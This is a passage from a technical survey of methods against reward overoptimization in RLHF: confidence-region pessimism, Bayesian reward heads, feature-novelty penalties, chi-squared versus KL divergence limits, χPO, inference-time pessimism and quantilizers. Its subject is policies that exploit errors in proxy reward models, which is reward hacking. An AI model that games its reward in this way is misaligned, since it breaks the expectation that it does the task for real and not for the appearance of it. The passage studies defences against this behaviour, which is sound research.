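$$\phi_{\text{worst}} = \hat\phi - \frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}$$

Because this minimum has a formula, training can proceed almost as in ordinary PPO:

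1. Generate responses with the current policy and compute $g$.
2. Shift the last layer's weights from $\hat\phi$ to $\phi_{\text{worst}}$.
3. Score the responses with the shifted weights and update the policy, usually with a KL penalty as well.
4. Repeat, since a new policy has a new $g$ and therefore faces different weights.

The minimum applies to the policy's whole value relative to a baseline, as condition 5 of the theorems requires. The usual ensemble rules don't meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues prove that taking the minimum this way is never more cautious than penalizing each response separately, because errors in different responses can cancel.

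Condition 3, that the region contains the true reward, depends on the radius. Zhang and colleagues found no practical way to derive the radius, so they tried $b^2$ values of 1, 5, 10 and 15. They kept the one that stopped the uncertainty from climbing late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. This is sensible tuning, but it doesn't establish how likely the region is to contain the true reward.

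The test of the uncertainty estimate $U$ used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, gave 30% of the comparisons random wrong labels, and ran PPO without a KL penalty. $U$ rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores grew. On summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less well, and using five models did not fix this. The test is easier than the one Gleave and Irving set. Both the gap and the unfamiliarity of the responses tend to grow as a policy drifts, so a measure can follow the trend without identifying which of two responses from the same policy the proxy overrates.

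With reward models fitted to human preferences, policies trained with AdvPO won 75 of 100 comparisons with ordinary PPO's on summaries and lost 18. Much of that advantage came from the reference responses, such as answers that people have marked as good. AdvPO with references beat AdvPO without them by 74 to 17. The fairest test of the pessimistic part compares AdvPO with a version of PPO that also used the references. AdvPO won by 55 to 39 on summaries and by 71 to 50 on 200 chat prompts. Both results favoured AdvPO, but neither margin would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

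### Bayesian reward heads

A Bayesian head replaces the single weight vector in the last layer with a probability distribution, so that every score comes with a variance. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues try a Gaussian process, which predicts the reward of a response from its similarity to recorded ones. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of recorded features, $k$ the similarity function, $K$ the table of similarities among the recorded responses and $\sigma_n^2$ the noise, the variance for a new response with features $e$ is

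$$\sigma^2(e) = k(e,e) - k(e,\Phi)\,[K + \sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}\,k(\Phi,e)$$

The recorded rewards do not appear anywhere in this formula. For a given similarity function and noise level, the variance depends only on where the data lie, so reversing every label would leave it unchanged. When similarity is simply the dot product of two feature vectors, the method becomes Bayesian linear regression, and the formula simplifies to

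$$\sigma^2(e) = \sigma_n^2\; e^\top\big(\Phi^\top\Phi + \sigma_n^2 I\big)^{-1} e$$

This equals $U^2$ up to a constant factor if $\lambda = \sigma_n^2$ and both use the same responses. The Bayesian and confidence-region approaches therefore measure the same uncertainty in the linear case, and neither can detect a bias in the labels.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the process to 2,000 random training points. Its variance also rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores. On summaries, however, the variance rose steeply between training steps 100 and 500, when the two scores still agreed. A penalty based on it would have held the policy back while the reward model was still reliable. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues preferred $U$ and left Bayesian methods to later work.

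### Penalizing unfamiliar features

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure unfamiliarity without a confidence region. They adapt a technique that encourages exploration in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to predict a fixed function of the situations an agent has visited. Its prediction error is high in new situations, and the agent gets a bonus for visiting them. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty and call the result *caution*.

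Their predictor $P$ is a small network that learns to reproduce $T(x,y)$, the internal features that the reward model computes in its first ten layers. Its training data are the language model's own responses to typical prompts, with no labels. In best-of-n sampling, the method then picks the response with the highest

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

The predictor reproduces the features of ordinary responses accurately and those of unusual ones less accurately, so unusual responses receive lower scores. The method takes little compute because it leaves the reward model unchanged and doesn't require training a second one.

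Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and counted a response as correct if its final answer was right. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all sample sizes, then the accuracy with 512 samples.

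| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the final accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% and removed most of the decline from the peak. More surprisingly, the middle row shows that using the penalty alone, which selects the most ordinary response, recovers 8.8 of those 9.6 points and beats the penalty and reward model together on both of the other tasks. With 512 samples on BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model to the penalty halves the accuracy.

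If dropping the estimated reward improves the choice, the penalty must be doing something other than correcting the estimate. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned misleading associations that dominated its scores on harder problems, whereas the penalty favoured responses with a familiar form. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that lacked the required answer format first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correctly formatted solution from 976th to first.

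Answer format probably explains a good part of the gain. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some present it in the wrong form, and the penalty filters those out. The reward model's score of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is also suspiciously low, because many of the benchmark's tasks offer only a few options and guessing would score higher. The reward model may have been selecting answers that the grading program could not parse. Avoiding such answers is useful, but a few lines of code that check the format might provide much of the same benefit.

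The penalty also needed a lot of weight. In the ablation experiments, $\lambda$ is the penalty's share of a weighted average, with 0 for the reward model alone and 1 for the penalty alone. The final accuracy on GSM8K was 72.5% at 0.2 and 81.0% at 0.8, where the penalty counts four times as much as the reward. (The paper gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. Only 0.8 fits the main result.)

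### Bounding error or detecting unusual text

Yu and colleagues do prove that caution bounds the error in a simplified setting. The true reward is linear and depends only on a set of familiar features. The reward model has the right weights on those features but also puts some weight $\theta_\perp$ on unfamiliar ones. If $y_\perp$ is the unfamiliar part of a response, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

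$$\hat r(y) - r^*(y) = \theta_\perp^\top y_\perp \;\le\; \lVert\theta_\perp\rVert\,\lVert y_\perp\rVert$$

They show that the prediction error approximates $\lVert y_\perp\rVert$, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty exceed the overestimate for every response, up to a small approximation error. The penalty therefore comes close to meeting the definition of an uncertainty quantifier. But the proof relies on the assumption that the reward model makes no errors in familiar features. It doesn't cover a reward model that gives too much weight to length, which is a familiar feature because it varies in any dataset.

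The setting does not produce overoptimization either, so nothing in it corresponds to the fall from 79.3% to 71.5%. Its responses follow a normal distribution, and ordinary best-of-n gets the same fraction of the best achievable true reward however many samples it draws. That fraction is 71% if the unfamiliar features contribute as much variance to the score as the true reward does. The true reward therefore keeps rising with $n$, as it does under regressional Goodhart, and the theorem shows only that caution makes it rise faster.

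The theorem also concerns predictors that learn to imitate a *randomly initialized* network, and that version did badly in practice. At a weight of 0.8, its final accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the version that imitates the reward model's own features, for which there is no proof.

Another experiment suggests that the penalty's size has no fixed relation to the reward model's error. Larger predictors reproduced the features about twice as accurately as small ones but selected worse answers, with final accuracies of 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that is too good also reproduces the features of unusual responses. A perfect predictor would give every response a penalty of zero and leave the reward model's errors uncorrected, so the developer has to limit the predictor's accuracy.

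The score is best understood as detecting text that is unusual for the language model that wrote it. The predictor was trained on responses from that model, not on those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. Yu and colleagues use the model's responses as a convenient substitute for the reward model's training data, but the two may differ if labellers judged a different model's writing. The method is then closer to keeping a policy near its reference than to putting a lower bound on reward.

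The theorems require the penalty to be at least as large as the error, but none of these four works reports how often it was. Gleave and Irving report a rank correlation, Zhang and colleagues report a trend during training, and the other two report the quality of the selected or generated responses. Anyone with a gold reward model could measure this directly by comparing the penalty with the proxy's overestimate of the difference in reward between each response and a baseline response to the same prompt. The responses that optimization selects matter most, since best-of-n can pick the few on which the penalty is too small.

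## Limiting divergence from the reference policy

A developer who doesn't know which responses a reward model overrates can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. This can help because reward models tend to be most accurate on text like their training data, which the reference policy's outputs often resemble. On this view, the usual KL penalty is already a form of pessimism, because it lowers a policy's estimated value as the policy moves away from the reference. But the theorems require a penalty at least as large as the error in the policy's estimated value. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence can meet that requirement if the developer knows the reward model's average error, whereas a KL penalty needs further assumptions.

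### How distance limits error

Let $\Delta(y)$ be the proxy reward of a response minus its true reward, and let $z(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which optimization has changed its probability. The policy's average error is then a weighted average over the reference policy's responses, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the weights from the errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[z\,|\Delta|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]}$$

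The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z^2] - 1$$

where the second equality holds because $z$ averages 1 under the reference policy. (Some papers define it as half this amount.) Writing $\varepsilon$ for the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

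If the chi-squared divergence is 3, for example, the policy's average error is at most $2\varepsilon$. The inequality holds for any source of error, including labeller bias, as long as $\varepsilon$ measures the gap from the true reward.

KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million times, and lowers the probability of every other response by a tenth. The KL divergence is $0.1\log 100{,}000 + 0.9\log 0.9$, or about 1.06 nats, which is nearly the same as for best-of-7 sampling. The chi-squared divergence is about $0.1^2/10^{-6}$, or 10,000. The last row of the table assumes that the reward model overrates the rare response by 1 and makes no other errors, so $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

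| | 10% on one rare response | Best of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 10,000 | 2.8 |
| Average overestimate | 0.1 | At most 0.000007 |

For the first policy, the inequality gives a limit of 0.1, which equals the actual overestimate. The two policies' errors differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so a penalty based on KL alone would be far too small for one or far too large for the other.

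The chi-squared divergence is large whenever KL is large. By Jensen's inequality, $1+\chi^2$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so at 10 nats the margin of error is at least 148 times $\varepsilon$. At 50 nats, which some reinforcement learning runs in earlier sections exceeded, it is at least 70 billion times $\varepsilon$. This inequality therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the policy stays much closer to its reference than those runs did.

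### Turning the inequality into pessimism

Huang and colleagues use this inequality to show that a chi-squared penalty is pessimistic in the strict sense. The work is Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The main step of the argument is that, for any $\beta > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2} \;\le\; \beta(1+\chi^2) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. Subtracting the right side from a policy's average proxy reward therefore gives a lower bound on its true value, for every policy at once. The last term is the same for all policies, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Maximizing the proxy reward minus $\beta\chi^2$ thus selects the policy with the best lower bound.

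Let $\pi^*$ be any policy that the result should match, and let $C = 1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measure its coverage. The usual argument for pessimism limits the loss relative to $\pi^*$ to

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt C)$ reduces this bound to $2\varepsilon\sqrt C$, twice the margin of error on the comparison policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 4$, the loss is at most 0.4. A larger $\beta$ restricts the policy more than necessary, while with a smaller one the penalty offsets less of the reward model's error.

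### When a KL penalty fails completely

A KL penalty can limit errors if very large ones are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the penalty fails if the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

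The proof raises the probability that the error exceeds $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and then lets $t$ grow. Suppose this probability is $1/t^3$ under the reference policy and $c=10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Policy's chance of exceeding it | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

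As the exploited responses get rarer and more overrated, the gain stays the same and the KL divergence falls to nearly zero. If the true reward has a thin-tailed distribution, it stays about the same as the reference policy's, because the policy so rarely behaves differently. The chi-squared divergence, however, grows in this example. Because the errors have finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

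These policies exist, but training may not find them. A bounded reward also prevents the extreme case, although clipping can misrepresent the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading program whose clipped reward would not account for very large gains and losses.

If the error is independent of the true reward and both have thin tails, a KL penalty works well. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Independence means that the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward, so a weaker penalty always raises the average true reward. (The paper's definition also counts exponential tails as thin. With those, the objective has no maximum once $\beta$ is too small, so the theorem needs somewhat thinner tails than it states.)

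The researchers tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B, to find out which case applies. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with thin tails, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found none worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, while its divergence from the reference policy would increase by 13.35 nats.

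The evidence is limited to two models and a partial search, and it concerns the tails of the scores rather than of the errors. It also doesn't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, because thin-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward shouldn't produce it under a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors depend on the true reward, for example because features that raise the score too much also make answers worse. A KL penalty isn't generally guaranteed to prevent overoptimization when the errors are dependent in this way.

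### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues put the chi-squared penalty into DPO by changing one function. DPO increases the value of $\beta\log z$ for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

so the loss for a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$ becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\phi\big(z(y_w)\big) - \beta\,\phi\big(z(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

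with the difference clipped, in either direction, at twice the largest gap that the true rewards allow. The function comes from the exact solution of the penalized objective. Under a penalty of the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$, the reward equals $\beta f'(z)$ plus a constant for each prompt, provided that no probability falls to zero. Half the chi-squared divergence contributes $z$ and KL contributes $\log z$, again up to a constant. The KL part is there to keep every probability positive, and its weight can be arbitrarily small without changing the guarantee.

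For responses with high scores, $z$ now grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under this penalty makes no response more than 11 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is about 22,000 times.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives A a probability of $1/2$, B and C each $1/(2n)$, and D the rest, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The only other candidate reward function swaps the values of B and C. With $n = 1{,}000$, there is about a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. Both candidates then fit the data equally well, so the fitted one may be wrong.

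Suppose it does, and $\beta = 0.05$. The KL-penalized policy gives C 96% of its probability and loses 0.48 relative to always choosing A. With the same mistaken reward, the χPO policy gives C only 0.5% and loses about 0.003. The KL-penalized policy also lowers the probability of every response in the data, a known side effect of DPO.

Tuning the KL penalty helps considerably in this example, reducing its loss to about 0.03 at $\beta \approx 0.145$. But the KL weight needed to control the error shrinks only with the logarithm of $n$, while the chi-squared weight can shrink with the square root of $n$. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that on some problems no KL weight gives a comparable guarantee.

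Their main theorem gives χPO single-policy coverage. With a suitable $\beta$, its loss relative to any comparison policy is, up to a constant, at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $V$ limits the differences in reward that those policies imply. The theorem has four assumptions: labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reference policy wrote both responses in every comparison, the class contains the ideal penalized policy, and $V$ is finite. The best $\beta$ depends on the unknown $C$. A developer who sets $\beta$ without knowing it gets a bound proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$. The exponential factor is the familiar cost of learning from lopsided comparisons, and it reaches about 22,000 at $R = 5$.

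The guarantee does not extend to cyclic preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that with such preferences, single-policy coverage is not enough for any algorithm, even when there are only two candidate preference models. They propose an iterative version for this case, but it requires the data to cover a good reply to every policy.

In a preliminary experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on summary comparisons, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. The table gives the win rates.

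| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, but the best results of the two methods are statistically indistinguishable. The comparison at equal $\beta$ also favours χPO, because it adds a second penalty to the one that DPO already has, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal KL. χPO also still declined with four passes at the larger $\beta$.

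### Limits for control tasks

In multi-step problems, limiting changes in the policy's actions may not be enough, because a small change in one action can lead to very different states. A driver who turns the wheel slightly differently at a junction can end up on another road. *Correlated Proxies* therefore limits the chi-squared divergence between *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The choice between limiting actions and limiting occupancy matters less for a language model, because its distribution over complete responses already determines which partial texts it reaches.

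The theory replaces $\varepsilon$ with the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Scale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under that policy. Then

$$\hat R = r\,R + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;W$$

where $W$ also has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with $R$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of $W$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and so

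$$\text{gain in } R \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\text{gain in }\hat R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With $r = 0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, the true reward must improve if the proxy rises by more than 0.3 standard deviations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the penalty's weight in the original units as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. A proxy with a higher $r$ therefore needs a weaker penalty.

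The experiments cover traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars are controlled to smooth the flow among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving, but not when a policy maximizes speed. A second network estimates the divergence between the learned and reference policies by learning to tell their behaviour apart. In all the environments, penalizing this divergence gave a higher true reward than penalizing changes in actions. Chi-squared divergence tended to be less sensitive than KL divergence to the weight of the penalty, and often gave a higher true reward.

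*Correlated Proxies* calls its resemblance to offline reinforcement learning superficial, because its problem is a wrong reward function, not missing data. The inequality is the same in both cases, but the size of the error has to be determined differently. Theorems for offline data derive it from the number of records, whereas in *Correlated Proxies* the designer has to supply $r$.

### Why best-of-n can get worse

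Best-of-n sampling never makes a response more than $n$ times as likely, so $1+\chi^2$ is at most $n$ and the average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. This limit grows with every extra sample. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for enough samples the loss relative to a comparison policy is, up to constants, at most

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

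The first term falls as $n$ grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set $R=1$, $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is about 1.03 for 10 samples, 0.19 for 160 and 1.00 for 10,000.

The second term reflects a real danger. Suppose 1% of responses are overrated by 0.5 and the rest are scored correctly, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A sample of 100 contains at least one overrated response 63% of the time, and best-of-n may return it. If instead 0.25% of responses are overrated by 1, $\varepsilon$ is the same and a sample of 400 is equally likely to contain one, but the possible loss doubles. The proof likewise uses a different problem for each $n$, so it doesn't imply that the loss on any one problem grows without limit, and in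 the first example the loss never exceeds 0.5.

Even with the best choice of $n$, the guaranteed loss of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible rate is $\varepsilon\sqrt C$. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general, because $n$ controls both the number of candidates and how strongly the reward model selects among them.

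Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, separates the two. It approximately samples from the policy that maximizes proxy reward under a chi-squared penalty:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw $n$ responses from the reference policy and score them.
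2. Find the $\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through a set of responses in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first one accepted. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Suppose a prompt has five equally likely responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. At $\beta = 0.1$, the constant is 0.5, and the ideal policy returns the last response 80% of the time and the fourth 20%. At $\beta = 0.5$, it can return any of the five, and returns the last 35% of the time. Best-of-n sampling with a large n would return the last response almost every time.

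Drawing more samples brings the algorithm closer to this fixed policy instead of making it select more aggressively. With a suitable $\beta$, the algorithm's loss is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which matches the best possible rate. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $R/\beta$, whereas imitating the KL-penalized policy in the same way can require a number exponential in $R/\beta$.

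The experiments used questions with checkable answers from the maths datasets GSM8K and MATH, and from the maths and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and 8,192 samples on GSM8K, best-of-n reduced the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while the pessimistic sampler raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the sampler raised it by 12.4%.

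Across three tasks and four reward models, the sampler had a higher average than best-of-n in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also chose the best $\beta$ for the sampler while leaving $n$ fixed for best-of-n. They suspect the gap is small because each answer is either right or wrong. The ideal policy then gives the correct answers the same relative probabilities as the reference policy does, and in theory a well-tuned best-of-n does nearly as well in that case.

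### Quantilizers

The idea of limiting the probability ratio is older. *Correlated Proxies* mentions quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, as an alternative approach to reward hacking. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|\Delta| \le \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\Delta|$$

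This limit requires only a finite mean absolute error, so it holds even when the error has infinite variance. The chi-squared divergence is $1/q - 1$, which gives a second limit of $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$, where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error. For $q = 1\%$, the average error is at most 100 times the mean absolute error and at most 10 times the root-mean-square error. The first limit is tighter when all the error is in a few responses, and the second is tighter when the error is spread evenly.

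A quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward of any policy with the same cap on its probability ratio to the reference policy. Best-of-100 stays within the cap of a 1% quantilizer, so its average proxy reward can't be higher than the quantilizer's. But drawing more samples raises the cap for best-of-n and not for a quantilizer.

### The cost to good but unusual responses

In April 2026, Yu and colleagues objected that limits on the whole distribution penalize all unusual responses, whether or not the reward model misjudges them. They therefore consider inference-time pessimism too conservative in practice. Block, one of the method's developers, is also an author of their paper.

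Limiting divergence can greatly reduce the chance of returning a good answer that the reference policy rarely writes. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model correctly gives it the top score. Best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic sampler can make it at most 11 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which is a probability of about 0.1%. Reducing $\beta$ would allow a higher probability, but it would do the same for an equally rare bad answer that the reward model overrates.

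The average error $\varepsilon$ does not distinguish the two responses. The lower bound of Huang, Block and colleagues implies that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the average error can do much better. An improvement requires information about where the reward model is wrong.

Yu and colleagues use a method called caution, which penalizes responses whose internal features are hard to predict. This penalty also depends on how unusual a response is, so it can reject good responses. Their main experiments compare caution with ordinary best-of-n, not the chi-squared sampler, so they don't show whether caution or the chi-squared sampler rejects fewer good responses.

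### Which conditions these methods meet

Conditions 1 to 3 of the preference theorems ensure that the margin of error contains the actual error. χPO needs all three, because it derives $\varepsilon$ from a Bradley–Terry fit. Inference-time pessimism, *Correlated Proxies* and quantilizers don't need the first two, because they measure error directly against the true reward.

Condition 3 is then the hard one to meet, because a developer can't be sure a penalty is large enough without knowing $\varepsilon$, $r$ or a similar quantity, and measuring any of these requires some access to the true reward. Even when $\varepsilon$ is known, a KL penalty may fail this condition unless the errors also have thin tails. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

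All of these methods depend on condition 4, because none can reliably find good responses that the reference policy almost never writes. The requirement is severe for long texts. If a comparison policy has a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 at each of 100 tokens, then $C$ is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000.

The chi-squared methods do better on condition 5. Their penalty applies to a whole distribution over responses, and χPO's analysis measures every reward relative to the reference policy's responses. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not affect inference-time pessimism, because $\lambda$ shifts by the same amount.

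The sampler and χPO also avoid the difficult max–min search in condition 6. The sampler gets close to the exact solution with enough draws. χPO needs only an ordinary training loss, but its theorem assumes that training finds the best policy in the class. Nobody can guarantee this for a neural network.

Limiting divergence doesn't help if the reference policy writes responses unlike those that labellers judged. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the kinds of responses in its data, but 1% of the reference policy's responses contain computer code, which the data lack, and the error on those is 3. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.32, three times the error measured on the labelled data. The reward model would have this error even if the policy never moved from the reference.

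The theorem requires the reference policy to have written the compared responses, but in the χPO experiment it can't have done so. The comparisons come from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, and the reference policy is a Pythia model released in 2023. One remedy is to measure divergence from the distribution that produced the data, but a developer often can't calculate that distribution's probabilities. Another is to have labellers compare the reference policy's own responses before optimization begins.

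## Training objectives that assume an unfavourable reward

A limit on divergence applies equally to every departure from the reference policy, but the recorded comparisons show that some departures are riskier than others. A reward function can rank a response last without contradicting any labels if nobody judged that response, but would contradict many if the response was frequently preferred. The max–min algorithm of Zhan and colleagues uses this difference by scoring each policy under the least favourable reward function that still explains the comparisons, then choosing the policy with the highest score. This search is impractical for neural networks, but several methods published since 2024 replace it with losses that developers can use in training.

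### A penalty in place of a confidence set

Zhan and colleagues also suggested replacing the confidence set with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly. An adversary may then choose any reward function $r$ in the class, and the pessimistic value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\big[J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)\big] + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

where $J(\pi;r)$ is the policy's average reward, $\mu$ is a baseline distribution of responses, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

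Suppose the policy always gives response $y$ and the baseline always gives response $b$. Direct comparisons of the two make up a share $s$ of the data, $y$ won a fraction $p$ of them, and no other comparison affects the gap between their rewards. If the adversary sets that gap to $\Delta$, the derivative of the total is $\eta + s(\sigma(\Delta)-p)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\sigma(\Delta) = p - \frac{\eta}{s}$$

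The ordinary fit has $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, so the adversary lowers the predicted win rate by $\eta/s$. The table uses $p=0.7$ and $\eta=0.005$.

| Share of the comparisons | Predicted win rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit, any share | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 0.5% | No solution | The lowest the class allows |

The penalty depends on the share of the data rather than the number of comparisons, so the pessimism fades only if the developer reduces $\eta$ as the dataset grows.

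The baseline term $J(\mu;r)$ again cancels per-prompt constants, which the adversary could otherwise lower without limit at no cost in $\mathcal{L}$.

### From the max–min problem to a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a KL penalty and solve

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\big[J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

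As written, every candidate policy needs its own worst-case reward function. Four steps reduce the problem to a single loss:

1. Exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary picks $r$ first and the policy responds.
2. Solve for the policy. The best response to $r$ is the familiar $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r(x)$ is the normalizing constant. This leaves

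$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_0\sim\mu}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_0)\big]+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

3. Write the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does: $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. The normalizing constants cancel, and the bracket becomes $-\beta\log\big(\pi_r(y_0\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)\big)$.
4. Drop $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)$, which training does not change.

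The result is

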